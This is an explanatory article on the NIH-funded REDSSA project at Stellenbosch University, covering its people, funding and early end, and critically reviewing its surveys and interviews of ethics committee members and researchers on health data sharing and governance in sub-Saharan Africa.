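# Keymanthri Moodley and the REDSSA project on the ethics of health data science in Africa

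## The project, its people and its funding

Research for Ethical Data Science in Southern Africa (REDSSA) was a project on the ethics and law of using large collections of health data in Africa. Keymanthri Moodley, a physician and bioethicist at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, led it with Stuart Rennie, a philosopher at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC). The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded it from September 2021. Health data science applies statistical and machine-learning methods to data such as hospital records, genomes, scans and phone locations, often pooled from several places and often collected for some other purpose. The team studied who may share such data, under what rules, and what the people the data came from ought to know. It ran two surveys and a series of interviews, and published legal and philosophical papers.

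Most of that evidence comes from many African countries at once, which matters to anyone interested in South Africa in particular. The grant title uses "Southern Africa", but "sub-Saharan Africa", the term on the university's pages, is the better description.

### Why NIH paid for separate ethics research

REDSSA was part of Data Science for Health Discovery and Innovation in Africa (DS-I Africa), a programme for which NIH (2021) announced 19 awards and about $74.5 million over five years. Seven awards went to research hubs, seven to training programmes, and one to the University of Cape Town to run a shared data platform and coordinate the programme. The other four, including REDSSA's, went to research on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of the work. Two of the hubs are in South Africa. One studies people who have several diseases at once, and the other studies the health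 effects of climate change, starting with heat.

Ethics has a separate budget, even though every study on people already needs approval from a research ethics committee (REC), because the usual model of consent often does not fit data science. That model relies on a researcher meeting participants and asking them, which often does not happen in data science. Scutti (2020), in *Conducting ethical data science research in Africa*, reported a panel discussion of the problem. Clement Adebamowo of the University of Maryland pointed out that big data sets may hold information that people never actively gave, which leaves it unclear what their consent covers. Pamela Andanda of the University of the Witwatersrand noted that some languages have no word for "genetics". Josephine Agyeman-Duah of Oxford warned that data can travel well beyond the study people agreed to join, and that partners with less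 money do not always have a voice.

In its July 2020 call for proposals, *Harnessing Data Science for Health Discovery and Innovation in Africa (DS-I Africa)*, NIH turned such worries into research questions. It asked whether patients and researchers see data science differently, what duties later users of a data set have, and whether communities, as well as individuals, have a claim to privacy. NIH also wanted the ethics teams to work inside the research hubs and advise them as problems came up. This arrangement involves ethicists early, but it also makes them colleagues of the people they advise. The money had to go directly to African institutions, which could bring in partners from elsewhere. NIH chose a cooperative agreement, a type of grant in which its own staff take part in the project after the award.

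Suppose a Cape Town hospital wants to send patient records to a university abroad for a study. A research ethics committee (REC) reviews the study. The Protection of Personal Information Act 4 of 2013 (POPIA), South Africa's general data protection law, limits what the hospital may do with the records, and the Information Regulator enforces it. A contract called a data transfer agreement (DTA) sets what the recipient may do with the data. If the hospital also sends blood or tissue, a material transfer agreement (MTA) sets what the recipient may do with the samples. If the records are stored in a collection that other scientists can apply to use, a data access committee (DAC) decides who may use them and on what terms. These are all parts of data governance, which means the laws, policies and procedures that control how people collect, store, use and share data.

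### The people

DS-I Africa's project page, *Research for Ethical Data Science in Southern Africa (REDSSA)*, lists Moodley as contact principal investigator, the one of the project's two leaders who dealt with NIH for the team. She came to the subject from clinical practice. According to searcHIV's *Keymanthri Moodley*, she became a family physician in 1997, finished a doctorate in bioethics in 2004 and ran clinical trials for over a decade. She also sat on her university's research ethics committee. InterAcademy Partnership's *Keymanthri Moodley* records that the health ministry appointed her to the National Health Research Ethics Council in 2010, and that a year later she re-established the clinical ethics committee at Tygerberg Hospital in Cape Town.

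Moodley has trained researchers and committee members for about two decades. This gave REDSSA easy access to ethics committees. It also means some of the people the project later surveyed may have learned research ethics from its leaders.

Moodley's position has changed since the project began. In November 2024, DS-I Africa's *Prof Keymanthri Moodley* listed her as Distinguished Professor and head of Stellenbosch's Division of Medical Ethics and Law. A year later, *Keymanthri Moodley*, a conference session profile from IFPMA, the international federation of drug manufacturers, described her as an emeritus professor at Stellenbosch, an adjunct professor at UNC and a member of the World Health Organization's expert group on ethics and AI. The division's staff list, Stellenbosch University's *Our Team*, names Vernon Louw, a haematologist, as acting head and does not include Moodley.

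Rennie, the co-principal investigator, has a master's degree in anthropology and a doctorate in philosophy, and much of his earlier work concerns the ethics of HIV research. He belonged to the project's conceptual group. According to Stellenbosch University's *REDSSA Conceptual Team*, the group's task was to do normative research on what data scientists should or should not do, and conceptual research on where ideas such as "group privacy", "anonymization" or "data justice" come from and what they mean in a given place. The group assumed from the start that such ideas carry values, and that those values may not be universal.

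Younger researchers did much of the fieldwork. Stellenbosch University's *REDSSA Core Team* describes Nezerith Cengiz as a bioethics graduate studying what research ethics committee members and researchers think about data governance. She is now a lecturer in the division. Siti Kabanda, who trained in public health, and Qunita Brown, a research psychologist, worked as research assistants. Jyothi Chabilall worked on an interview study of South African researchers. The wider team included lawyers, data scientists and specialists in public engagement.

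Around this core, the project built a network of bioethicists from 12 countries, including Cameroon, Ethiopia and South Africa. Two South Africans, Shenuka Singh and Theresa Burgess, chaired it. Stellenbosch University's *REDSSA African Consortium of Bioethicists (ACB)* gives the group's purpose as understanding how data protection in different countries affects data sharing. The network's agenda covered national legislation, material and data transfer agreements, data access committees and how research ethics committees review applications that involve sharing. The members also wanted sharing to be fair, without widening the gap between researchers in richer and poorer settings. A few members were not bioethicists, including a provincial manager of the Treatment Action Campaign, a South African health activist group.

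### Three phases and three values

The team planned to begin Phase 1, the research phase, with conceptual work, including work on "data sovereignty", which the proposal treats as a balance between protecting data and sharing them responsibly. Because most people find digital data hard to picture, the team would then crowdsource ideas through an open call to the public and use the results to make educational tools. Once these were ready, it would interview people involved in data science about the problems they met and the gaps they saw in existing rules. Meanwhile, ethics consultants would be based in the research hubs.

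In phase 2 the team would write guidance documents on the conduct and governance of data science, drawing on phase 1 and on international practice. Phase 3 was meant to continue after the grant ended, with annual conferences and the ELSI Data Science Southern African Network (EDSSAN), which would keep answering ethical questions from the hubs.

The guidance was to rest on solidarity, sharing and mutual benefit, which DS-I Africa presents as "important concepts in Southern African moral frameworks based on communal good." Much research ethics starts with the individual, and with whether that person agreed to the use of their data. A communal starting point adds the questions of what people owe to those the data could help, and what the community that supplied the data gets in return. On this reading, the principle of mutual benefit limits sharing, since it would rule out sending a data set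 abroad if the resulting papers and products benefited only people outside Africa.

The proposal does not go that far, however. It covers the values in one sentence, links them to the need for many parties to cooperate in health data work, and leaves open what should happen when a patient simply does not want to share. The values were also chosen before the interviews began, which is slightly at odds with the project's promise to build guidance from evidence and the conceptual group's aim of taking no value for granted.

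### What the team delivered

The crowdsourcing went ahead with the Youth Cafe's *Announcing An Open Call On Community Engagement In Data Science Research*, which invited creative ideas for telling communities that researchers collect and share sensitive health and location information in large anonymized data sets. *Data science research in sub-Saharan Africa* (2023), a paper from the project, defends the method as a participatory starting point with ethical problems of its own. At a seminar in October 2023, Karel Caals, who worked on public engagement for the project, described using Twitter and LinkedIn to reach people aged 18 and over, and noted that reach depends on having followers. One limit of this approach is that people who answer a call on LinkedIn are probably not the patients who find data most abstract.

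The team also made educational posters, pamphlets and a short video on how health data travel from patients to data scientists. Stellenbosch University reports testing and distributing them, starting at two Cape Town hospitals, Tygerberg and Netcare N1 City. The division's website, Stellenbosch University's *DSI-Africa*, also lists a study of whether the video improved what South African dialysis patients know about the use of their health data. This is one of the few parts of REDSSA with only South African participants, and it would test the video on the people it is for. The listing gives the study's title but no results.

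Seminars were the most regular output. The first took place near Stellenbosch and online on 11 and 12 April 2022, and the university lists others for October 2022, October 2023 and November 2024. The two October events seem to have been part of an older series, with a new subject. Moodley and Rennie already ran Advancing Research Ethics Training in Southern Africa (ARESA), a training programme for ethics committees, and Stellenbosch University's *ARESA Newsletter* (2022) describes its tenth annual seminar, held on 27 October 2022, as being on data ethics. The eleventh followed on 13 October 2023. Stellenbosch University's *ARESA Newsletter* (2023) gives it a different title from the one on the REDSSA page and lists other NIH grants as its funding.

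The 2023 seminar presented REDSSA's work to the right audience, 68 delegates from research ethics committees in Southern Africa. Chabilall presented the views of South African researchers, who shared data more confidently where the process was well regulated. Brown reported on researchers across sub-Saharan Africa and called for better resources and firm guidelines. Lillian Omutoko of the University of Nairobi spoke about consent forms in multilingual countries, where participants may not understand a term such as "data controller". Singh then had the delegates sketch icons for common data terms, and Burgess advised them to use obvious, standard symbols. For the last seminar on the list, there is only an announcement in Stellenbosch University's *DMEL Newsletter* (2024) of a meeting in Cape Town from 12 to 14 November 2024.

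DS-I Africa's *Publications* lists at least 19 REDSSA papers from 2022 to 2024, some from a 2023 special issue of a South African journal. Four of the 19 are also credited to INFORM-Africa, a research hub that works on pandemics, so there was some collaboration of the kind NIH had asked for.

None of those 19 titles is a guidance document. Stellenbosch University still described the guidance as future work, and said the project would establish EDSSAN in 2024 with help from the existing African Bioethics Network. No later evidence of either has surfaced. Judging by the public evidence, the team carried out most of phase 1 and the meetings from phase 3, while phase 2 and the lasting network remained plans.

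### The grant and its early end

NIH had capped each ELSI award at $400,000 a year for at most five years, or $2 million in all. It obligated (formally committed) less than half of that, $896,204, to Stellenbosch University for REDSSA, according to HigherGov's *U01MH127704*, a private website's copy of the federal grant record. The grant began on 15 September 2021. Its end date moved from 31 July 2026 to 31 January 2025, eighteen months earlier. The record doesn't include a reason for the change, and no public explanation has been found.

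These figures come only from HigherGov, without confirmation from an NIH or other US government page, and HigherGov's copy has some inconsistencies. Its summary lists the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases as the awarding body, while its detailed table lists the National Institute of Mental Health, which fits better because NIH had put that institute in charge of the ELSI awards. A table of budget accounts adds up to only $793,983. Other sources give the dates some support. Stellenbosch advertised the grant as running from 2021 to 2026, and the IFPMA profile of November 2025 refers to the research in the past tense.

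REDSSA's sister project in South African law, DS-I Africa LAW at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, won its award under the same call in the same month. HigherGov's *Cooperative Agreement U01MH127690* lists its funding as $1,178,898 and shows that its end date moved from July 2024 to July 2025. Whatever cut REDSSA short therefore did not affect all four ELSI projects in the same way. REDSSA's early end also does not obviously explain the missing network, since the team had planned to set up EDSSAN in 2024, while the grant was still running.

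## What the surveys of ethics committee members and researchers found

In 2022 the REDSSA team ran two online surveys, one of members of research ethics committees (RECs) and one of researchers who work with large amounts of data. The two resulting papers came out on 30 May 2023 in the same special issue of the *South African Journal of Science*.

### Who answered

Cengiz, Kabanda and colleagues (2023) reported the first survey in *Exploring perspectives of research ethics committee members*. They invited 300 committee members between April and July 2022, and 140 (47%) completed the questionnaire, from 34 of the 49 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. About two thirds served on the committee of a single institution and about a quarter on a national one. About 42% had at least eight years' experience, so inexperience with committee work in general does not explain the gaps they reported.

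Kabanda, Cengiz and colleagues (2023) collected 160 responses from researchers in 43 countries between June and September 2022 for *Data sharing and data governance in sub-Saharan Africa*. Most respondents had doctorates, and just over half worked in universities. Only 13 said they worked as data scientists, and only two worked for companies. Three quarters generated the data they used, so the survey mostly records the views of people who would be providing data to others.

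The team recruited participants for both surveys through the professional networks of Stellenbosch University's Centre for Medical Ethics and Law, and then through referrals. To find researchers, it also searched online and advertised in newsletters and through a clinical trials network. It did not report how many researchers it approached, so the second survey's response rate is unknown.

For this reason the percentages do not estimate how common a view or problem is in Africa or in any one country. Such an estimate would need something like a random sample from a list of committee members or researchers. The team instead aimed for at least one respondent per country, which is a sensible way to get a broad first look but gives small countries more weight than their numbers warrant. Kabanda and colleagues suggest that a larger sample would allow findings to be generalised. It would reduce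 random error, but respondents reached through the same networks would still differ from other researchers in the same ways.

How respondents were selected could have biased the results in either direction. People in the network of a centre that trains ethics committees probably know more about research rules than most of their peers, which would make the real gaps in knowledge larger than reported. But people who struggle with data studies may have been keener to answer a survey on the subject, which would make the real gaps smaller.

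### What committee members reported

Of the 140 committee members, 82 (59%) said their country had a law on research data protection, 17% said it had none, and 24% were unsure. 48% knew of national restrictions on sending research data abroad.

Among ethics committee members, 53% said their institution had a separate material transfer agreement for biological samples, but only 36% said it had a separate data transfer agreement (DTA). In response to another question, 24% said it had a document combining the two. Yet 74% said their committee had to review such agreements. Many committees may therefore be reviewing data contracts without an institutional template to compare them with.

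Moodley and Rennie (2023), in their introduction to the special issue, *The many faces of the big data revolution in health*, say the survey identified inadequate regulation and inexperienced reviewers. Members' answers on regulation were more mixed. Some 45% thought their country's data protection law adequate and 19% thought it inadequate, while the rest were unsure or said there was no law. For data transfers abroad, the figures were 40% and 25%. Members rated their own institutions' data protection policies slightly higher, with 51% considering them adequate and 21% inadequate. Even so, about 70% thought data sharing could be better regulated, both in their countries and at their institutions.

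Cengiz and colleagues write in the paper's abstract that 64% of members believed they lacked experience with data-intensive protocols (a protocol is the detailed plan of a study), but they inferred this figure from the mix of protocols that members reviewed, many of which did not involve data sharing. A member with a long and varied caseload could therefore be counted as inexperienced despite having reviewed a fair number of data studies.

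A better sign of trouble is that 66% of respondents found protocols involving data sharing at least somewhat difficult to review. Almost a quarter were unsure whether they handled such protocols, because they did not fully understand what "data sharing" and "big data" covered. The survey is less clear on whether a lack of training is the problem, because the paper reports the share with no training in reviewing such protocols as 14% in the results section and 32% in the discussion, without explaining the difference.

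About 64% of respondents also said their institution had no data access committee (DAC) to decide who may use stored data, though several of them may have been describing the same institution. Some respondents wanted institutions to set up DACs but expected trouble finding members with the right range of skills. One suggested a data subcommittee under each REC, but added that training the existing committees would be better. Another complained that the lawyers who draft data rules have no training in research ethics.

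### How well members knew the law

Most of these figures are self-reported, but Cengiz and colleagues checked the answers to one question against existing privacy laws. The question asked respondents whether their country had a law on research data protection. Excluding 33 people who were unsure, 81 of 107 (76%) answered correctly.

| Member's answer | Country had a privacy law | Country had none | Total |
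|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, there is a law" | 67 | 16 | 83 |
| "No, there is not" | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Total | 77 | 30 | 107 |

The 76% figure overstates how well informed members were. It excludes those who were unsure, and only 58% of all 140 members answered correctly. Also, 77 of the 107 members who gave a definite answer worked in countries with a law, so if all 107 had simply answered "yes", 72% would have been correct. Among these 107, 87% of those in countries with a law answered correctly, compared with only 47% of those in countries without one, where the rest believed that a law existed.

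In another respect, the check may be too harsh. The question was about research data protection, but the team compared the answers with privacy laws in general. A member whose country had a general privacy act but no law specific to research could reasonably have answered "no" and been counted as wrong. The team also did not name its legal source, and the choice of source matters because countries can have privacy provisions without a full data protection law. In the same journal issue, Kabanda and colleagues put the number of sub-Saharan countries with a comprehensive law in force at about 18.

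Many individuals answered this question wrongly, but their errors partly cancelled out. 83 people reported a law and 77 had one, so the total was close to the truth. Nobody knows whether errors cancelled out in the same way on the survey's other questions, so it would be a mistake simply to reduce every other figure by a quarter.

Members' opinions on whether national law is adequate seem the least reliable. The team checked their answers and found that 59 of the 140 members were wrong or unsure about whether a law existed, so they could hardly judge its quality. Answers about institutional policies and DACs may be more reliable, since members presumably know their own workplace better, but the team did not check them. The finding that 66% found reviews difficult is more reliable, because people can report their own difficulty without knowing any law.

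### What researchers would share, and for what

Of the researchers surveyed, 88% said that lack of access to others' data holds back science, and 72% said it had limited their own work. If other researchers' data sets were easy to get, 92% would use them, and the same percentage said they would share their own in return.

Of the 160 researchers, 134 (84%) were willing to put at least some of their data in a public repository with no restrictions, but only 88 (55%) would do this with all of it. Willingness rose to 88% when researchers could attach either privacy and ethical conditions or conditions on governance and access. Kabanda and colleagues take this as a sign that good governance promotes sharing.

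The rise from 84% to 88% is a difference of seven people, and the questions are not really comparable. Kabanda and colleagues, who published their blank questionnaire as a supplement, asked whether conditions would make respondents "more likely" to share. On its own, the answer supports their position, since nearly nine in ten said that rules on access would encourage them, but it does not measure how much more respondents would share. The drop of 46 people between sharing "some" data and sharing "all" is easier to interpret, and suggests that many researchers hold at least some data they would not release without restrictions.

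The most common reason for not making data available electronically, chosen by 42%, was the lack of frameworks making it mandatory to share. Lack of money came next, at 32%, followed by not having the right to release the data, at 27%. In their discussion, Kabanda and colleagues shorten the first reason to a lack of governance frameworks and argue that data protection policies could give researchers the confidence to share. But researchers who chose that reason may simply have meant that nobody required them to share, which a funder's rule would address and a privacy law would not.

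Most researchers were willing to share their data in return for credit. The paper's abstract gives the shares as 89.4% for co-authorship and 77.6% for the chance to collaborate, but neither figure matches the paper's table. In the table, 139 people (86.9%) accepted co-authorship, and 89.4% is the share who accepted formal citation. The 140 who accepted collaboration make up 87.5% of the sample, so the apparent preference for co-authorship over collaboration comes from an arithmetic error. Fewer researchers (77.5%) were willing to offer co-authorship to people whose data they used.

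The authors describe the sample as almost equally split on money. That is roughly true of royalties, which 84 people accepted and 69 did not. Commercial use "with profits" had 66 in favour and 86 against, while "without profits" had 72 in favour and 80 against. It is odd that fewer people accepted commercial use with profits than without, but the questionnaire did not specify whose profits these were, so some respondents may have pictured a company making money from their data. 105 people objected to using other researchers' data commercially without paying those researchers profits, and 85 objected to doing so even with payment. A general dislike of trading in research data would explain this pattern, but so would confusion about the questions.

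Some 65 researchers (41%) said their organisation or project had no formal process for storing data after a project ends. The same number said it offered no training in data management, and 83 (52%) said it provided no money for managing data beyond the project. About 106 were satisfied with how their data were stored in the long term. At least 11 people must therefore have been satisfied despite having no formal process, which is a reason not to treat satisfaction as evidence of good practice.

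About 39% also shared data informally, by email or through services such as Dropbox. In the free-text answers, most respondents described no steps to protect shared data, and those who did tended to mention encryption, passwords and firewalls. In *More must be done to promote effective, ethical data sharing*, an article for a wider readership, Kabanda, Cengiz and colleagues (2023) called for long-term funding, training and standard templates for DTAs. Templates would probably be the cheapest of these, but they would not help a researcher who has nowhere to store the data.

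### What the surveys show about South Africa

South Africa was among the six countries with the most respondents in both surveys. Neither paper gives the number of South African respondents in its text or tables, and both show the spread of countries only on a map. The team must have the number for the survey of researchers, because the first item on that questionnaire was the respondent's country. The published supplement to that survey contains only the blank questionnaire, and the committee survey has no supplement.

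The totals allow a rough estimate of how many people responded from each of the top six countries. In the committee survey, the other 28 countries supplied at least one person each, which leaves at most 112 for the six, or fewer than 19 each on average. The same calculation for the researchers leaves at most 123, or about 20 each. South Africa could have had well above the average. In a group of 20, one person changes a percentage by five points, and even with a random sample, a result of 50% would be uncertain by about 22 points either way.

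In their one direct comparison between countries, Cengiz and colleagues report "consensus" among South Africans about cross-border data transfers, whereas Kenyans and Nigerians were divided. They suggest that awareness of the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) may explain the consensus, but do not state what the South Africans agreed on. They may have agreed that restrictions exist, which would show awareness, or that the restrictions are adequate, which is a matter of opinion. A small group recruited largely through one university's contacts might also agree for other reasons.

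One respondent, almost certainly from South Africa (the paper identifies countries only by number), complained in a free-text comment that clinicians involved in research know too little about POPIA. This is one person's view, and it concerns clinicians rather than committee members, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone in South African research knows the act.

South Africa had POPIA, so when answers were checked against the law, any South African who gave a definite answer fell in the group in which 87% were right. South African committee members may have known their law better than the overall 76% suggests. The finding that many members wrongly believed their country had a law does not apply to them.

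Kabanda and colleagues compared researchers' views in the six countries with the most respondents and found that most were similar. Views differed on organisations' involvement with data and on what counts as a fair exchange, but they do not report which countries differed or in which direction. The figures on storage, training, credit and payment come from those questions, so the pooled percentages are a poor guide to South Africa. The general willingness to share data probably does hold there, at least among the researchers who responded.

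## What the interviews found

The REDSSA team also interviewed 36 people (20 members of research ethics committees and 16 health researchers) to add depth to the survey answers. The interviews took place online, in English, and lasted about 45 minutes on average. Some interviewees had volunteered when they answered a survey, and the team recruited the others much as it had recruited survey respondents. Because the two groups overlapped, agreement between the surveys and the interviews is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

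*Cross-border data sharing through the lens of research ethics committee members* (Cengiz, Kabanda and Moodley, 2024) reports interviews with one committee member from each of 20 countries, held between June 2022 and February 2023. The team also interviewed one researcher from each of 16 countries between July 2022 and April 2023, and divided the results between two papers. *Data as scientific currency* (Chabilall, Brown and colleagues, 2024) covers the obstacles to sharing data, and *Trust as moral currency* (Brown, Chabilall and colleagues, 2024) covers the remedies. One of the 16 researchers was South African. The committee paper identifies countries only by number, so the 20 members may not include a South African.

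### What committee members struggled with

One committee member complained that researchers ask for data before they have written a protocol, let alone had it approved. Others described incomplete transfer agreements and doubted that each country involved in some multi-country studies could manage the data.

Consent was a harder problem because researchers write a consent form for one study, and years later someone wants the data for another that nobody had foreseen, such as building an AI model. By then it may be impossible to find the participants to ask again, and the committee member who raised this did not know how to solve it. A bioethicist on another committee said that researchers must inform participants of any use beyond the original purpose. If both are right, much reuse could not go ahead. The bioethicist also recalled a student who took hospital specimens abroad for a PhD without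 the patients' consent.

Removing names does not always keep participants anonymous. One member described refusing a journal's request for the transcripts from a study of people living with HIV, because readers might have identified some participants.

Some members felt their committees lacked the expertise to review such studies, and some wanted compulsory minimum training before anyone joins a committee. Cengiz and colleagues describe a "unanimously expressed need" for training in their abstract, but their results section attributes this need to interviewees in general and quotes one of them. They also recommend accrediting members to review data-intensive studies, which might raise standards but could leave smaller committees short of reviewers. They acknowledge that they did not learn how committees dealt with the problems interviewees described, so the interviews offer little guidance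 on what the training should teach.

### Two disagreements about transfer agreements

Committee members disagreed about whether to merge the DTA, which covers data, with the MTA, which covers biological samples. Supporters argued that the two belong together because the data come from the sample. Opponents feared that a merged document would be less rigorous, since a reviewer might concentrate on the samples and skim the data terms, or the reverse.

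Supporters and opponents of merging the data and sample contracts have different kinds of study in mind. If a laboratory sends blood abroad for sequencing, a single contract makes sense because the blood and the sequence raise linked questions about consent and later use. If a hospital sends only patient records, most of a merged contract would be irrelevant. One supporter of merging noted that people sometimes ask for data alone or samples alone. A common agreement with separate sections for data and samples would probably satisfy most interviewees.

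Interviewees also disagreed about whether each country should have one standard DTA or leave the matter to institutions. Supporters of a national agreement thought it would remove the inequities that arise when every institution writes its own, and reduce reliance on foreign rules. A member from a country with no rules on data sharing said that, without them, guidance has to come from the person asking for the data. But a research medical officer thought it "almost impossible to plug all the gaps" in a national agreement and preferred agreements between institutions or even between research groups.

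The case for a national agreement seems stronger where the local institution is weak, because a small hospital negotiating with a rich foreign university can point to terms it did not write itself. The objection is to a rigid national agreement, and a national template that institutions could add to would address much of it.

Members were also divided over who should review a DTA. Some thought ethics committees had the right mix of skills. Others preferred lawyers or a data access committee. A few members did not know what a data access committee was.

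### What researchers feared

The clearest fear in the interviews was of "scooping", when someone else publishes a result first. A bioinformatician explained that a better-equipped team can take shared data, ask the same question and finish the analysis sooner. Another researcher said that some funders require data to be made public within a year of a study's end. That may be enough time for one or two papers before others can publish from data that took years to collect.

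Interviewees also complained about a lack of credit. A virologist said that the people who produced the genetic sequences behind COVID-19 tests and vaccines had been disregarded. Interviewees in both groups described "helicopter research", in which foreign scientists collect data or samples in Africa and analyse and publish them elsewhere. A vet on a national ethics committee said that some visiting scientists bring in local colleagues while they wait for approval, then leave those colleagues' names off the paper.

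Researchers also worried about commercial use of the data. One asked whether people who had agreed to a genomic study had also agreed to a product based on it. Another said that he could promise a community a share of any money from his own work, but could not bind later users of the data to that promise.

Chabilall and colleagues conclude that there is "significant discomfort" about sharing data and reluctance to do it. But many of the quotations they print are about other people. Interviewees said that "most scientists" were uncomfortable with putting data in a repository, or that "many people" were scared to share. One recalled a consortium, subject to an NIH sharing policy, in which only two members were willing to share. The interviewees know the field, so these reports are useful, but they are weaker evidence of the interviewees' own reluctance. At least one of the 16 had deposited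 data for a journal and expected to do so again.

### The Wellcome Sanger dispute

Brown and colleagues cite a dispute over the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genomics centre, as a recent example of the exploitation that makes African researchers cautious. According to *Stellenbosch in touch with communities involved in Sanger DNA study*, in Research Professional News, whistleblowers alleged in October 2019 that Sanger had used hundreds of African DNA samples to develop commercial applications without the donors' consent. Some came from the Nama people of Southern Africa. Stellenbosch University, which had collected some of the samples, had already demanded them back.

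The Wellcome Sanger Institute denied the allegations in *Sanger Institute refutes allegations of misuse of African DNA data*. It said that a barrister had investigated in 2018 and found no wrongdoing, and that intellectual property lawyers it consulted later had found no breach of contract. One employee had proposed commercial use, which the institute did not pursue. It said it had commercialised no product based on the research and would make no money from it.

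The university's later account appears on an undated conference poster by Malherbe and Harriman, *When Research Collaboration and Equitable Partnerships Go Wrong*. Stellenbosch had sent the samples to a partner in the United States under an MTA that prohibited passing them on without the university's written consent. Without that consent, the samples then went to a second American university and from there to Sanger. Malherbe, who works at Stellenbosch, and Harriman blame the American partner for failing to uphold the MTA when a researcher left.

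The two accounts are partly compatible, since Sanger may have broken no contract of its own even if the samples reached it through someone else's breach. But Malherbe and Harriman maintain that Sanger did use the material commercially, although they name no product. Reports also differ on whether Stellenbosch got its samples back. TimesLIVE's *Stellenbosch University demands return of DNA samples* (2019) reported that the university had received neither samples nor data, while the university told Research Professional News that, to the best of its knowledge, all the remaining samples had come back.

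Brown and colleagues mention neither Sanger's denial nor their own university's part in the dispute. None of the interviewees they quote mentions Sanger, so Brown and colleagues themselves made the link between this case and researchers' distrust. Moodley (2020), in *Africa’s genetic material is still being misused*, had already treated the case as a failure of both legislation and research oversight. She called for signed agreements before any transfer and for "tiered" consent, in which participants choose which future uses they accept. Stellenbosch says, however, that the samples were moved despite a signed agreement that contained the right clause.

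### The remedies they proposed

Many of the researchers wanted national rules first, because a law is binding, unlike an institution's guidelines. One wanted a data protection act in place before anyone drafted guidance on sharing. These researchers had less faith in continent-wide rules, which one thought would have to be so generic that every country would still need its own.

A data protection law mainly protects the people the data describe. It does little to stop a faster team from publishing first, and it doesn't require anyone to credit the researchers who collected the data. An embargo would better address the fear of being beaten to publication. One researcher suggested two or three years of exclusive use before data become public, and wanted later users to ask the original investigator's permission. Without a time limit, a permission rule would also let investigators block rivals,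 or critics who want to check their results.

Some remedies concerned routine data management. Researchers lose data when devices fail, and cloud computing becomes expensive if nobody knows to switch off a rented machine. The bioinformatician said that many people give up on sharing because preparing old data takes too long, but that sharing data kept well from the start is "almost like clicking a button". A computer scientist suggested including the cost of data management in grant applications.

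The third group of proposals concerned reciprocity, or giving something back to partners and communities. The virologist wanted an equivalent of the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty that covers sharing the benefits of genetic resources such as plants but not human material. A researcher who works with San communities described returning to the Kalahari to present a published paper, and splitting a cash award between the San Council and the PhD student who had done the work. Both acts depended on one person's conscience. Chabilall and colleagues cite a more formal proposal from the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation, under which companies would give 1–3% of net profits to healthcare infrastructure or humanitarian work.

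Brown and colleagues conclude that trust and research integrity matter more than laws and guidelines. Their interviewees talked about honesty and transparency, but they also asked for binding laws, signed agreements and control over access, which people tend to want when they do not trust each other. The Sanger case partly supports Brown and colleagues' conclusion, since a contract is of limited use if a partner ignores it and nobody notices.

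Brown and colleagues argue for more data sharing partly because of AI. A medical algorithm trained on data from few African patients may work less well for them. Good data from Africa, they say, would make global data sets more diverse and reduce this bias. This argument comes from the paper's abstract and background section, and the interviewees they quote do not discuss it. The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because developers would also have to use the data and test their products on African patients, and those patients would need access to the products. The virologist made a similar point about vaccines, which may never reach the people whose data helped to develop them.

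### Why the survey respondents sounded more willing

In the survey by Kabanda and colleagues, 84% of researchers were willing to put at least some of their data in a public repository without restrictions. The interviews seem to show the opposite, and much of the difference probably comes from how the team asked its questions and reported the answers.

The survey asked people what they would be willing to do, often under conditions that would protect them. The interviewers asked about challenges, and Chabilall and colleagues devoted a paper to those. In the companion paper on solutions, based on the same 16 people, Brown and colleagues describe researchers as "just as willing and determined to share data" on regulated platforms. The interviewees look reluctant in the paper on challenges, but both descriptions can be accurate, since someone may be happy to share data under good rules and think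 the present ones are bad.

People may also describe themselves more favourably than they describe their colleagues. Survey respondents who ticked "agree" were describing their own good intentions, while many interviewees were describing what others do. Researchers with a grievance may also have been more willing to spend 45 minutes talking about it. The team kept survey answers anonymous and collected volunteers' email addresses on a separate form, so it could not easily compare a person's survey answers with their interview.

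Evidence of what researchers actually do falls somewhere in between. Sukums, Ngowi and colleagues (2025), in *Experiences of Health Research Data Sharing Among Researchers in Sub-Saharan Africa*, surveyed 160 members of three German-funded research networks in late 2021. They found that 102 (64%) had shared a data set, but only 42 (26%) had used an institutional repository. The sample differed from REDSSA's and included people at German institutions, so the gap between 84% and 64% does not show how many researchers failed to share data after saying they would. The survey does suggest that many researchers share data, often by less public routes than the repository in the REDSSA question.

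### Were 16 interviews enough?

Interview researchers often aim for "saturation", the point at which new interviews produce no new themes. The team claims to have reached it "at a continental level" with both groups. Brown and colleagues report that the interviews with researchers continued until the answers became repetitive, by the sixteenth interview. Chabilall and colleagues also claim saturation, but report that only 16 researchers were available after nine months of effort.

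These accounts can both be true only if the answers began to repeat just as the volunteers ran out. That could have happened, but the shortage of volunteers would have ended the interviews anyway. The team did not publish a count of new themes in each interview, which would have let readers judge whether the answers were repeating. The method also produced some repetition, because the interviewers asked everyone about the same topics and the analyst then looked for those topics in the transcripts, as well as for new ones.

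The team interviewed one person per country, so repeated answers can show that a worry such as scooping is shared across countries, but not that the team heard the main concerns in any particular country. Cengiz and colleagues do not claim that they did. A second Kenyan or South African might well have raised something new, especially about the law, which differs widely between countries. Cengiz and colleagues justify claiming saturation for the continent as a whole by saying that most English-speaking countries had similar ethical challenges, but that leaves out the French- and Portuguese-speaking ones.

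### Older evidence from South Africa

Both papers on the researchers mention a separate, in-depth interview study in South Africa, which the team was about to submit to a journal in 2024. No published version has surfaced. The closest substitute is *Developing Ethical Practices for Public Health Research Data Sharing in South Africa* (2015), for which Denny, Silaigwana and colleagues spoke to 32 people at three South African research organisations between May and September 2014, some individually and some in groups.

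None of the 32 objected outright to sharing anonymised data for academic or public health purposes, but senior researchers feared losing publications to people who had not collected the data. Some compared data sharing to a colonial trade in raw materials. None thought private companies were suitable recipients. They also tended to want control over data they had collected but few restrictions on data they got from others, which may be another reason researchers can sound both willing and reluctant to share. REDSSA's interviewees voiced many of the same fears eight years later, but only one of the researchers among them was South African, so it is unclear whether POPIA has eased those fears in South Africa.

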